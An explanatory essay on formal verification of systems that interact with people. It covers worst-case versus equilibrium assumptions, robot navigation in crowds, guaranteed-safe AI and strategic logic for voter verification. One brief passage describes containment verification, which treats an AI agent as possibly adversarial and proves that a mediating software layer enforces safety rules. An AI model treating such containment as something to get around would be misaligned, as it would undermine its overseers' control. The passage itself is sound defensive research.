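# Rational verification and game-based model checking with human players

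## What a verifier has to assume about people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every situation in the model of the system and its surroundings, rather than only those that testers happened to try, so engineers use it on processors, aircraft controllers and cryptographic software.

A processor interacts with other machines, and engineers know fairly well what those can do. Robots, cars, voting systems and medical devices also interact with people, so whoever models them has to decide what those people may do. In practice, the model may allow everything that is physically possible, or only what a person with known goals would sensibly do. Computer scientists call the second approach rational verification, and it uses game theory to define sensible behaviour. The model may instead allow the steps of a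 known task plus a few slips, or assign probabilities to human actions based on past data. If people do something the model left out, the proof does not cover what happens.

### States, runs and requirements

Model checking is the most automatic kind of verification. An engineer describes the system as states and transitions. A state records everything relevant at one moment. At a crossing with a signal, for example, it might include the colour of the light, whether a car is on the stripes and whether a pedestrian is. A transition connects a state to one that can come next. A run is an unending sequence of states, each connected to the next by a transition, and represents one complete way things could go.

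A program called a model checker searches this graph for a run that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the engineer can follow this counterexample step by step to the failure. If an exhaustive search finds none, the requirement holds in the model. The main obstacle is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each can combine into ten billion states, so much research has gone into ways of searching without listing them one at a time.

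Requirements need a precise language too. Amir Pnueli proposed the most common one, linear temporal logic (LTL), for computer programs in 1977. Its formulas describe whole runs. The operator G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment, now or later". Two examples for the crossing:

- G ¬(car ∧ pedestrian): a car and a pedestrian are never on the stripes together.
- G (button → F walk): whenever someone presses the button, the walk signal eventually comes.

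The no-collision formula is a safety property, a requirement that a stated bad event never happens. Any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the violation. The button formula is a liveness property. No finite wait violates it, because the signal might still come. A car that never moves satisfies the no-collision formula, so designers usually need both kinds of property.

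A model also has to represent both choice and chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell the robot's controller can send it east or southeast. If the controller picks east, the robot moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The choice of direction is an example of nondeterminism, because the model assigns it no probability. A strategy settles every such choice by giving the next action after every possible history. With a strategy fixed, only chance remains, and a computer can work out how likely the robot is to reach its goal. Verification, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it, requires a property to hold under every strategy, for example that the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. Finding a single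 strategy that works is a separate task, which they call synthesis.

In this one-player model, they list the presence of humans alongside noisy sensors and faulty hardware as a source of uncertainty, to which the modeller attaches probabilities. A person is then a disturbance with known statistics and has no goals. In a game, the person has a strategy as well. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cover stochastic games, in which several players make choices and chance also affects the outcome. The logic used for these games borrows from alternating-time temporal logic a way to state what a group of players can bring about whatever the others do.

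### The allowed set

With a strategy on each side, every guarantee about a system among people has the same general form. Write s for the system's strategy, φ for the requirement and H for a set of human strategies:

*for every h in H, every run that s and h produce together satisfies φ.*

The guarantee covers only the strategies in H, the allowed set of human behaviours. Where chance plays a part, "satisfies φ" becomes "satisfies φ with probability at least p", and the role of H stays the same.

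Suppose an engineer enlarges H, the set of allowed strategies, to H′. A proof for H′ also covers H, since every strategy in H is also in H′. But a proof for H may not hold for H′, because a single added strategy may lead to a collision. A larger set therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer systems can meet it. The largest possible H contains every strategy the model permits, including any chosen deliberately to make the system fail. Proving the requirement for that set is called worst-case, or adversarial, treatment.

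At the opposite extreme, H is empty and every system passes. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, point out that this can happen when H contains only rational behaviour. In their version of the problem, one player, the Leader, stands for the system, and the test checks whether the Leader's objective holds against every rational response of the other players. In some games where players care about their long-run average reward, no response is rational in the strict sense, so the test accepts a Leader that may be unsafe. For such games, Brice et al. propose a stricter test, against responses that are as rational as the game allows.

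Brice and colleagues give two reasons for restricting H to rational behaviour. The first is that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write down step by step how a person will act, while it may be easier to identify what the person is trying to achieve. The second, they argue, is that a system is usually meant to be correct only when the agents around it act in line with their own objectives. The first reason is convincing, since it takes little research to know that pedestrians want to cross unhurt. The second is more doubtful when the requirement is a safety property. If a car hits a pedestrian who misjudged the gap, few people would accept that the pedestrian's mistake made the car's behaviour correct.

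A smaller H doesn't always make the checking easier for a computer, either. Brice and colleagues prove that rational verification is undecidable for energy games, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every such game. In these games, each player must keep a stock of something like fuel or money from running out.

### A car and a pedestrian

The following example illustrates what "rational" means. A driver and a pedestrian reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each chooses Go or Wait without seeing the other's choice. If only one goes, that person gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0. If both wait, both get 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −9.

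| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | car −9, pedestrian −9 | car 1, pedestrian 0 |
| **Car waits** | car 0, pedestrian 1 | car 0, pedestrian 0 |

The worst case of an action is the lowest payoff it can bring, over everything the other player might do. For the car, the worst case is −9 for Go and 0 for Wait. A designer who plans for the worst case therefore makes the car wait, which is safe whatever the pedestrian does but means the car never gets across.

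A best response is an action that earns a player the most given the other player's action. The pedestrian's best response is to wait if the car goes, earning 0 instead of −9, and to go if the car waits, earning 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone plays a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by deviating alone. The crossing has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and in the other, the pedestrian goes and the car waits. It is not an equilibrium for both to wait, since either could gain 1 by going, or for both to go, since either could avoid the loss of 9 by waiting.

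Now take a car whose controller always goes. If H contains both of the pedestrian's actions, the no-collision requirement fails. If H contains only best responses to what the car does, the pedestrian always waits and the proof succeeds. The car is the same in both analyses. There is no collision in either of the two equilibria, and yet a driver and a pedestrian who each expect the other to give way will both go. (A third equilibrium, in which both choose at random, allows collisions too.)

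Most real encounters unfold over time, and in such games a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose the car moves first, in full view, and the pedestrian's strategy is to step out whatever the car does. A driver who believes this will wait. Neither side can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the car did come through, the pedestrian would not step out, because doing so would hurt the pedestrian too. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. Brice and colleagues prefer it for games with sequences of moves for this reason. It also requires a stronger assumption about people, that they will respond sensibly even in situations they did not expect to reach.

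### Allowing for mistakes

Both kinds of equilibrium leave out the person who knows the better action and takes the worse one anyway. The softmax model, also called quantal response, puts that person back. It supposes that people choose better actions more often, though not always. If u(a) is the payoff of action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number λ, the sensitivity, measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the behaviour approaches a best response.

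If the car goes, the pedestrian's payoff is −9 for going and 0 for waiting. At sensitivity 0.5, the probability that the pedestrian goes is exp(−4.5) / (exp(−4.5) + 1), or about 1.1%. At sensitivity 1, it is about 0.012%. Over 10,000 encounters with such a car, that means about 110 collisions at the lower sensitivity and about one at the higher. Only the sensitivity differs between the two cases, and nobody can observe it directly in traffic. Researchers usually estimate it from laboratory experiments, with mixed results.

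A softmax model gives every action a probability above zero. If some pedestrian behaviour would lead to a collision, a verifier using this model therefore cannot guarantee that the car will never collide. It can give only a bound on the probability of a collision, and that bound is as reliable as the estimate of λ.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

The same choice faces researchers who want proofs about advanced AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI, and that developers should equip such systems with quantitative guarantees. Their proposal needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects everything outside it; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification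 relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure. (By "safety" they mean whichever requirements matter most, a broader sense than the one in verification.)

Many of an AI system's effects come about through people, so the world model often has to include them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They remark that a model that good would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest nondeterminism instead. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of them perhaps random, and the verifier has to check the specification against every combination of one behaviour per person. Six people with ten possible behaviours each give a million combinations.

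An advantage of this scheme is that nobody has to predict what people will do, but someone still has to choose the sets. If the sets contain everything a person could do, the result is worst-case treatment, and the AI may end up like the car that never crosses. If they leave something out, whoever chose them is assuming that people won't do it.

One of the paper's examples, an autonomous car, combines several answers. Its world model includes models of humans with their preferences and objectives, which the authors expect to be probabilistic and partly learned from data. While the car drives, onboard monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. When the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over, which relies on weaker assumptions and maintains a smaller core of requirements. In effect, the designers prove more requirements for a small H than for a larger one.

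Human behaviour can also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a test in which an autonomous car drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. The result suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the estimate would no longer apply. They raise this as an objection to testing, but it applies equally to a proof whose allowed set of human behaviours comes from observations of the first few months.

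They offer a simple calculation of how modelling errors weaken a proof. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then one should believe that the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 37%. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a thousand steps take less than two minutes. The figure is a lower bound, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, but it is too low to be much use as a guarantee. To raise it to 99% over the same thousand steps, ε has to fall to about one in a hundred thousand, which would be hard to achieve with any model of a pedestrian.

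Some object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Their reply is fair, because an explicit assumption is easier to check than a hidden one, though it can still be false.

Since 2024, research has shifted towards problems that involve fewer people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest dedicated effort among those described here, a £59m programme that Dalrymple launched. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general AI models had improved faster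 than he expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised ones and build a broader set of verification tools. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), puts cybersecurity first and still lists robots in human environments as a possible later application. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has dropped a planned funding call for systems that act on the physical world and is spending £22m on eight projects about proofs for production software and hardware.

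Worst-case assumptions suit security because defenders expect attackers to try everything. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies them to the AI itself. It assumes that an AI agent may output any action, and proves that the software layer between the agent and the outside world enforces the safety rules in every case. This works because the agent's output passes through the layer before taking effect, but engineers can't put such a layer between a pedestrian and the road.

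When a system shares a road, a workbench or a hospital ward with people, there still has to be a basis for choosing the allowed set. What did the designers of such systems assume about people, what did they prove from that assumption, and does the proof still hold given what people actually do? The most important question is whether assuming that people play an equilibrium can support a safety guarantee, or whether only assuming the worst case is sound.

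## A robot stopped by a crowd: the cost of assuming the worst

A mobile robot moving through a crowd can get stuck like the car that always waits at the crossing. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. The robot's planner (the program that chooses its path) looks for a route that avoids everyone. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. There is usually a way through, since people in the same crowd keep walking.

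### How the predicted regions grow

A planner works out the robot's path for the next few seconds, a period called the planning horizon. To be safe against every pedestrian, it has to keep the robot away, at each moment during that period, from everywhere a pedestrian might be.

Suppose a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 1.3 metres per second, an ordinary walking speed. After t seconds, the pedestrian may be anywhere within 1.3t metres of the starting point. If we allow half a metre for the width of the two bodies, the robot's centre must stay out of a circle of radius 0.5 + 1.3t metres. The radius is 1.8 metres after one second and 4.4 metres after three.

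If pedestrians stand at the corners of a square grid, the gap between two neighbours closes when the radius of the circles around them reaches half their spacing. The circles cover the whole floor when the radius reaches half the diagonal of a grid square, or about 0.71 times the spacing.

| Spacing | People per m² | Gaps between neighbours close after | No free floor left after | Distance the robot covers by then |
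|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.06 | 1.2 s | 1.8 s | 54 cm |
| 2 m | 0.25 | 0.4 s | 0.7 s | 21 cm |
| 1 m | 1 | at once | 0.2 s | 5 cm |

The last column assumes a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second, the top speed of one that Trautman later tested in a cafeteria. That robot needs 20 seconds to cross six metres of floor, and by then each circle has a radius of more than 26 metres. With a 20-second horizon, one person in the room rules out every path. Standing still isn't safe either, because the person could walk into the robot. A planner with no safe option left usually stops by default. If it instead picks the least bad path, then picks again a moment later from slightly different measurements, the robot dithers between paths.

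Most planners predict with probabilities rather than hard limits, but the regions grow in much the same way. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, shows this for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. If Σ is a matrix that measures the uncertainty about a person's position and velocity, then each step of prediction without a new measurement changes it to

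Σ′ = AΣAᵀ + FWFᵀ.

The first term carries errors in velocity over into position. The second adds the effect of random accelerations, and W sets their size. The area that probably contains the person therefore keeps growing until the next measurement.

### Why perfect prediction doesn't help

Some planners try to prevent freezing by using more detailed models of how people walk. Others hold the uncertainty in their predictions at a small fixed value, on the grounds that the robot will measure again before the error matters. Trautman accepts that these methods work in sparse crowds, but argues that in dense ones a robot would freeze even with perfect predictions.

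The planner gives each possible robot path a cost, made up of its length and penalties for collisions, and looks for the path with the lowest expected cost. If it knows exactly where each of n people will walk, the cost depends only on the robot's path and the n fixed paths of the people. Adding a person never frees any space, so the lowest achievable cost can't fall as n grows. In a room of fixed size, it eventually becomes too high for any path to be acceptable. Uncertainty makes this worse because each person might then be anywhere in a larger area of the floor. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go all the way around them, although they would have let it through.

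The predictions are "perfect" only in the restricted sense that they give each person's future path, which stays the same whatever the robot does. The allowed set therefore contains one fixed strategy per person. Shrinking the set normally makes a requirement easier to meet, but here the robot still can't get through. A real pedestrian's strategy includes a response to an approaching robot, and that response creates the free space. The argument is convincing for predictions that leave the response out.

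### A joint model of robot and crowd

Trautman considers two ways of including people's responses to the robot. One is to predict how people will react to any path the robot might take. He rejects this because, if the model predicts that everyone gives way, the planner can send the robot anywhere, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. This objection applies to assuming that everyone yields, but a model of reactions could also include people who don't. His preferred method, interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd.

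A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over the paths someone might walk. The model starts with a separate distribution for each person and for the robot, based on recorded movements. It then couples them with a weight, ψ, which penalises paths that come too close. For every pair, at every moment, ψ contains the factor

1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the repulsion. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, about 0.4 at distance h and about 0.99 at three times that distance. The probability of a complete set of paths, given the measurements z so far, is

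p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) · … · p(f_n | z_n).

Here f_R is the robot's path, the other f's are the people's paths, and Z rescales the total probability to one. Sets of paths with near-collisions become improbable, and sets in which everyone gives way a little become more probable. The computer draws many sets at random, weights them by ψ and finds the most probable one. The robot takes the first step of its path in that set, and the computer repeats the calculation with new measurements about ten times a second.

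The planner therefore chooses paths for both the robot and the people, and relies on the people to follow theirs. This resembles an equilibrium assumption, because each party must follow its part of an unannounced plan. But the model has no payoffs and does not check whether a pedestrian would do better by walking straight on.

### Lunchtime in the cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested whether such cooperation would improve navigation in practice. They sent a wheeled robot across six metres of a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, collecting 488 runs from some 800 attempts over about three months. Crowds reached one person per square metre, nearly shoulder to shoulder. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. An early version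 of the robot was nearly invisible to patrons in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe. A noncooperative planner, which steered around each person's most likely path and did not expect them to react, was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. A planner using interacting Gaussian processes was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. An extended version, which also modelled the several places a person might be heading for, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. At most densities, the extended version was nearly as fast as a human driving the robot by remote control.

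These totals overstate the benefit of the extended version, because more of its runs took place in thin crowds. Weighting its results at each density to match the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds raises its unsafe share from 19% to about 32%, which is half the noncooperative planner's rate rather than a third. Trautman and colleagues report that all these planners consistently failed in the densest crowds, above 0.8 people per square metre.

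They also tested a simple reactive planner. It drove the robot straight towards the goal, predicted the crowd's movement half a second ahead (the time the robot needs to stop from full speed) and chose the fastest speed it rated safe from six options. It was never unsafe, but its journey times rose steeply as the crowd grew denser, and above 0.55 people per square metre the robot stopped moving forward.

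Trautman and colleagues conclude that a model of cooperation is important for both safety and efficiency. The safety claim holds when the comparison is with the noncooperative planner, but that planner didn't use worst-case assumptions. It relied on one likely path per person, and many of its failures came from creeping along the walls, where the robot's movements weren't precise enough. The reactive planner came closest to using worst-case assumptions, and its problem was getting stuck.

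### Doing without cooperation

Later researchers tried to reduce freezing in other ways. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, so that the robot learned to coordinate with people during training. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, designed a method for moderately dense crowds that doesn't assume cooperation. Their program uses a depth camera to predict where nearby pedestrians will be shortly, then draws the smallest convex shape around the predicted positions of those getting closer to the robot. The robot turns by the smallest angle that avoids this zone, or passes behind the nearest person. In crowds above one person per square metre, a learned policy takes over.

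In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. Three earlier methods froze every time, while Frozone never did. With 15 pedestrians in a corridor, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best of the other three. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say they can't eliminate freezing without human cooperation, and that their real-world tests were easier because people generally helped to avoid collisions. Their guarantee that avoiding the zone protects the robot holds only if pedestrians continue roughly as predicted, so it doesn't cover anyone who suddenly turns.

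Recent robots do better in some settings, but the problems seen in the cafeteria persist. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) presents a method for computing which accelerations would lead to a collision. In its physical test, a robot travelled about six metres among six pedestrians and reached its goal without colliding or freezing. The pedestrians made no effort to cooperate, but they walked independently of the robot and didn't try to block it, which would have been harder to handle. *CoopUQ* (2026) reports 48 trials with real robots in four everyday settings. Collisions occurred mainly in crowded narrow corridors, where a surrounded robot could hit the wall. Most timeouts occurred because the robot cautiously slowed down or went back and forth.

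It is unclear how dense a crowd current methods can handle. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations neither report controlled densities nor test on crowds denser than those in training. Methods also differ in what they assume about people. The planner in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts its horizon to the crowd. *CoCoNav* (2026) instead calibrates no-go regions around pedestrians to a chosen error rate, so it accepts a small share of misses by design.

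### Keeping the worst case and weakening the requirement

All this is good evidence that worst-case planning can leave a robot with nothing useful to do, but not that worst-case proofs are unsound. If the set of allowed human behaviours contains everything a person can physically do, no pedestrian can make the proof false. The robot freezes because no strategy that gets it anywhere also satisfies the requirement. To change that, a designer can allow fewer human behaviours, as the cooperative planners do, or keep them all and weaken the requirement.

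A robot cannot guarantee that it will never touch anyone, since a person can always walk into it while it is parked. A weaker requirement, which roboticists call passive safety, is that the robot is at rest before any contact. In linear temporal logic, this is written G ¬(contact ∧ moving).

The proof starts with the robot at rest. The controller allows a move only if the robot could still brake to a standstill afterwards before anyone could reach it. Otherwise the robot brakes, and the previous check ensures that it has room to do so. The requirement therefore holds at every step, whatever people do and however long the journey lasts.

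The planner now has to look ahead only as far as the time the robot takes to stop. The cafeteria robot stops from full speed in half a second, and waiting for the next measurement adds a tenth of a second. In those 0.6 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 78 centimetres and the robot about 10, so a clearance of 90 centimetres is enough for full speed. At 5 centimetres per second, the robot stops much sooner and needs only 25 centimetres.

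Passive safety lets the robot move in denser crowds. On the grid with two-metre spacing, where no plan for avoiding contact lasted even a second, the robot can now pass between two neighbours at about 15 centimetres per second. With one-metre spacing, there is no clearance between neighbours, so it still has to wait until somebody moves.

The proof still assumes that the sensors detect everyone who could reach the robot, that the brakes work, and that nobody exceeds the assumed speed. Allowing for a jogger at 3 metres per second raises the clearance needed for full speed from 0.9 to 1.9 metres. So even in a worst-case model, somebody has to choose a limit on how people move, as designers of automated cars do for other drivers. But such a limit is much easier to defend than a belief about people's intentions.

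A more troubling problem is that passive safety doesn't protect people from a robot that has stopped. The requirement is met even if a patron trips over a stationary robot at knee height and is badly hurt, if the robot stops directly in front of someone who has no time to react, or if it blocks a doorway during a fire. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave people enough room to stop or turn, but this again assumes that they will use it.

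### When one person does not make room

Trautman expects his cooperative planner to cope with someone who won't yield. As the robot approaches, the measurements increasingly show that the person isn't moving aside, until this evidence outweighs the model's initial expectation and the robot goes around. That is plausible, but a guarantee would need a bound on how soon it happens. If the robot and a pedestrian start three metres apart and close the gap at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has about 1.3 seconds before it must start braking to stop in time. Nothing in the model ensures that the prediction will change by then.

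A proof that assumes everyone cooperates no longer applies if one person doesn't, and a larger crowd is more likely to include such a person. Suppose each patron independently makes room 99% of the time. With 30 patrons, the chance that at least one doesn't is about 26%.

In one such case in the cafeteria experiment, a patron was inspecting the robot while its program was starting up. With a collision imminent, the robot stopped moving forward and turned on the spot to look for a free path. The patron noticed and moved around with it, always staying in front. Trautman and colleagues call this the "robot dance". The expectation of cooperation was wrong, but the robot didn't drive into the patron, because a separate rule stopped its forward motion when a collision was close.

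That suggests using a cooperative model to choose a proposed next move and a worst-case check to determine whether the robot may carry it out. *CoCoNav* has a similar structure, with a check on every plan and a certified fallback, although its regions allow for some errors. If the worst-case check is for passive safety, the safety proof covers every pedestrian within the speed limit, so none of them can make the robot run into them. Only the robot's progress depends on people making room, and someone who refuses to move can hold it up indefinitely.

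## A voter under pressure: what a person can guarantee in alternating-time temporal logic

A robot that keeps enough stopping distance can avoid driving into anyone, whatever people do, but it can cross the room only if they let it. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for stating both kinds of claim. An ATL formula names a group of players and a goal, and is true if those players can achieve the goal however everyone else behaves. The named players may be people. For example, designers of voting systems want voters to be able to check that nobody has altered their votes, and to resist anyone who pressures them. Proving that voters have a strategy for doing so is of little use unless a real voter could carry it out.

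### Games and coalitions

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) interprets these formulas on a concurrent game structure, which has finite sets of players and states. The structure specifies which basic statements are true in each state and which moves each player has there. In each round, all players choose their moves simultaneously, and the combination determines the next state. A player with nothing to decide in a state has a single move there.

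For a group of players A, called a coalition, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in A have strategies that together make φ true on every run that can result, whatever the other players do. The requirement φ can use G and F, as in LTL. It can also use X, which refers to the next state, and U, where p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p holds until then.

At the unmarked crossing, ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ G ¬collision is true because the car can always wait. The formula ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ (¬collision U across) means that the car can guarantee getting across without a collision. It is false because the pedestrian might step out whenever the car goes. The coalition ⟨⟨car, pedestrian⟩⟩ can achieve the same goal by taking turns.

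Alur and colleagues define the truth of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ through a contest between two imaginary opponents. In each round, a protagonist chooses the moves of everyone in A, then an antagonist who wants φ to fail chooses the moves of everyone else. People outside the coalition may not want φ to fail, and may even share the coalition's goal, but the formula does not represent their preferences. A proof of ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ G safe is therefore a worst-case claim about people, covering even behaviour that equilibrium-based checking would exclude as irrational.

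### Working backwards from the goal

Alur and colleagues use a railway crossing as an example. The players are a train, whose choices we can attribute to its driver, and a controller who decides whether the train may pass the gate.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | driver | outside (stay), requested (ask to enter) |
| Requested | controller | granted, outside (refuse), requested (delay) |
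| Granted | driver | inside (enter), outside (give up the permission) |
| Inside | controller | inside (keep the gate closed), outside (reopen it) |

To check a formula, the algorithm repeatedly applies an operation called Pre. For a coalition A and a set of states S, Pre(A, S) contains every state from which A can force the next state to lie in S. If A makes the choice in a state, at least one possible next state must be in S; if someone else makes it, all of them must be.

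The formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G ¬inside means that the controller can keep the train out forever. The algorithm starts with the three states where the train isn't inside, and deletes those from which the controller cannot keep the next state in the set. It deletes "granted", because the driver can enter from there. It keeps "outside", since both of the driver's choices lead to states still in the set, and "requested", since the controller can refuse. Another pass deletes nothing, so the formula is true in "outside" and "requested". The calculation also yields a strategy for the controller, which is never to grant a request.

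When players want to reach a goal, the set grows instead. To check ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩ F inside, the algorithm starts with "inside" and adds "granted", from which the driver can enter. It can't add "requested", because the controller might refuse, or "outside", because neither of the driver's choices there leads to a state in the set, so the driver alone can't guarantee getting in from outside. If the coalition also includes the controller, the algorithm adds "requested" and then "outside", and the formula is true in every state.

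Alur and colleagues also define a version of ATL with fairness assumptions. Suppose a controller who receives infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many of them. Then the driver can guarantee entry by asking again after every refusal. The assumption makes the formula true by ruling out every controller who refuses forever.

A modeller can also shrink the allowed set without stating an assumption, by leaving out a move. The driver in this model, for example, has no move for entering without permission. If we add a transition from "outside" to "inside" for a driver who ignores the signal, the controller can no longer guarantee that the train stays out.

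### What the players can see

Alur and colleagues prove that the algorithm can run in time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions and ℓ is the length of the formula. A richer logic, ATL*, allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, but model checking it takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. Even for plain ATL, m can be very large. If ten voters each choose among five moves in the same state, that state alone has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, transitions.

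These results assume that every player sees the whole state. People rarely do, so a proof that relies on this assumption can overstate what they are able to guarantee. To model partial information, Alur and colleagues give each player a list of observable statements and require the player's strategy to depend only on those. Suppose an attacker has infected one of two voting machines, and the voter can't tell which. With full information, she could guarantee a private vote by using the clean machine, but with partial information she has no such strategy, because neither machine is clean in both cases.

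Checking also becomes much harder. The problem takes exponential time in the worst case for a single player with partial information, and Alur and colleagues report that it is undecidable for coalitions whose members see different things.

The problem becomes decidable again if strategies may depend only on what a player sees now, not on the past, because there are then finitely many to try. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method. The algorithm guesses a strategy that prescribes the same action in states that look the same, deletes the transitions it never uses, and checks φ on all remaining paths. Checking one strategy is quick, but a real computer can't guess and may have to try exponentially many. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) emphasises that the difficulty also depends on how compact the system's description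 is, and revisits an earlier classification of the problem for compact descriptions.

### Strategies short enough to follow

Even a strategy without memory can prescribe a separate action for each of a billion states, which a computer can store but a person can't learn. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano therefore proposed natural strategies, which are short lists of rules. Each rule pairs an action with a condition that the player can observe, and the player follows the first rule whose condition holds.

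The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, excluding brackets. "Has ballot" counts as one symbol, and "start or outside" as three. In the resulting logic, NatATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ means that the coalition A has a natural strategy of size at most k that secures φ whatever the players outside A do.

In *How to Measure Usable Security*, Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2021) applied this logic to vVote, a voting system that the Australian state of Victoria used in its 2014 election for remote voters and voters with disabilities. A vVote ballot lists the candidates in random order. The voter scans it at a computer and enters her preferences, and the computer prints a receipt with her preference numbers in ballot order but without the names. She compares the receipt with the candidate list, shreds the list and takes the receipt home. Without the list, the receipt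 doesn't reveal her vote. After the election, she can look up the receipt's serial number on a public web page, the bulletin board, and check that the preference numbers there match those on her receipt.

A first attempt to express her ability to verify her vote might be that she can eventually either complete the check successfully or report an error. Jamroga and colleagues point out that a voter could satisfy this by reporting an error without looking. They prefer

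⟨⟨voter⟩⟩^≤k F (check_ok ∨ check_fail),

where the two statements stand for the possible results of the check on the bulletin board. They show that the formula is true for k = 17 with the following strategy:

1. At the start, after comparing the receipt (whether or not it matched), or once outside the polling station: move on.
2. At the polling station: hand over the document.
3. With a ballot in hand: scan it.
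4. After scanning: enter the vote.
5. After voting: compare the receipt with the candidate list.
6. When ready to cast the vote: send it.
7. After sending it: shred the candidate list.
8. After shredding: leave.
9. If the coercer asks for the receipt: don't share it.
10. At the bulletin board: do the check.
11. Otherwise: do anything possible.

The first rule's condition has seven symbols and each of the others counts as one, for a total of 17. Under the first rule, the voter also carries on when the receipt is wrong, although the vVote procedure is to cancel the vote. The formula permits this because it requires only that she get a result from the bulletin board, so a short strategy that satisfies it is not necessarily good advice.

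Jamroga and colleagues also considered more thorough checks, as well as attacks by a coercer. In some attacks the coercer works with the voter, and in others with an intruder who infects the voting computer and reports how the voter voted.

| Goal | Coalition | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Check the vote on the bulletin board | voter | 17 |
| The same, with two optional checks at the polling station | voter | 24 |
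| Check serial number and preferences as separate steps | voter | 21 |
| Compare them symbol by symbol | voter | 31 |
| Give the coercer the receipt | coercer, voter | 18 |
| The same, and punish the voter only if she withholds it | coercer, voter | 28 |
| Punish the voter exactly when she disobeys | coercer, intruder | 15 |

(The rules printed for the strategy of size 24 add up to 23.) Each size is an upper bound, because a shorter strategy may exist. The researchers wrote the strategies by hand. In the workshop version of the study, *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020) used the model checker UPPAAL to confirm that its four voter strategies work. For each strategy, they removed from the model every action the strategy rules out and checked that all remaining runs reach the goal, which took at most a few seconds.

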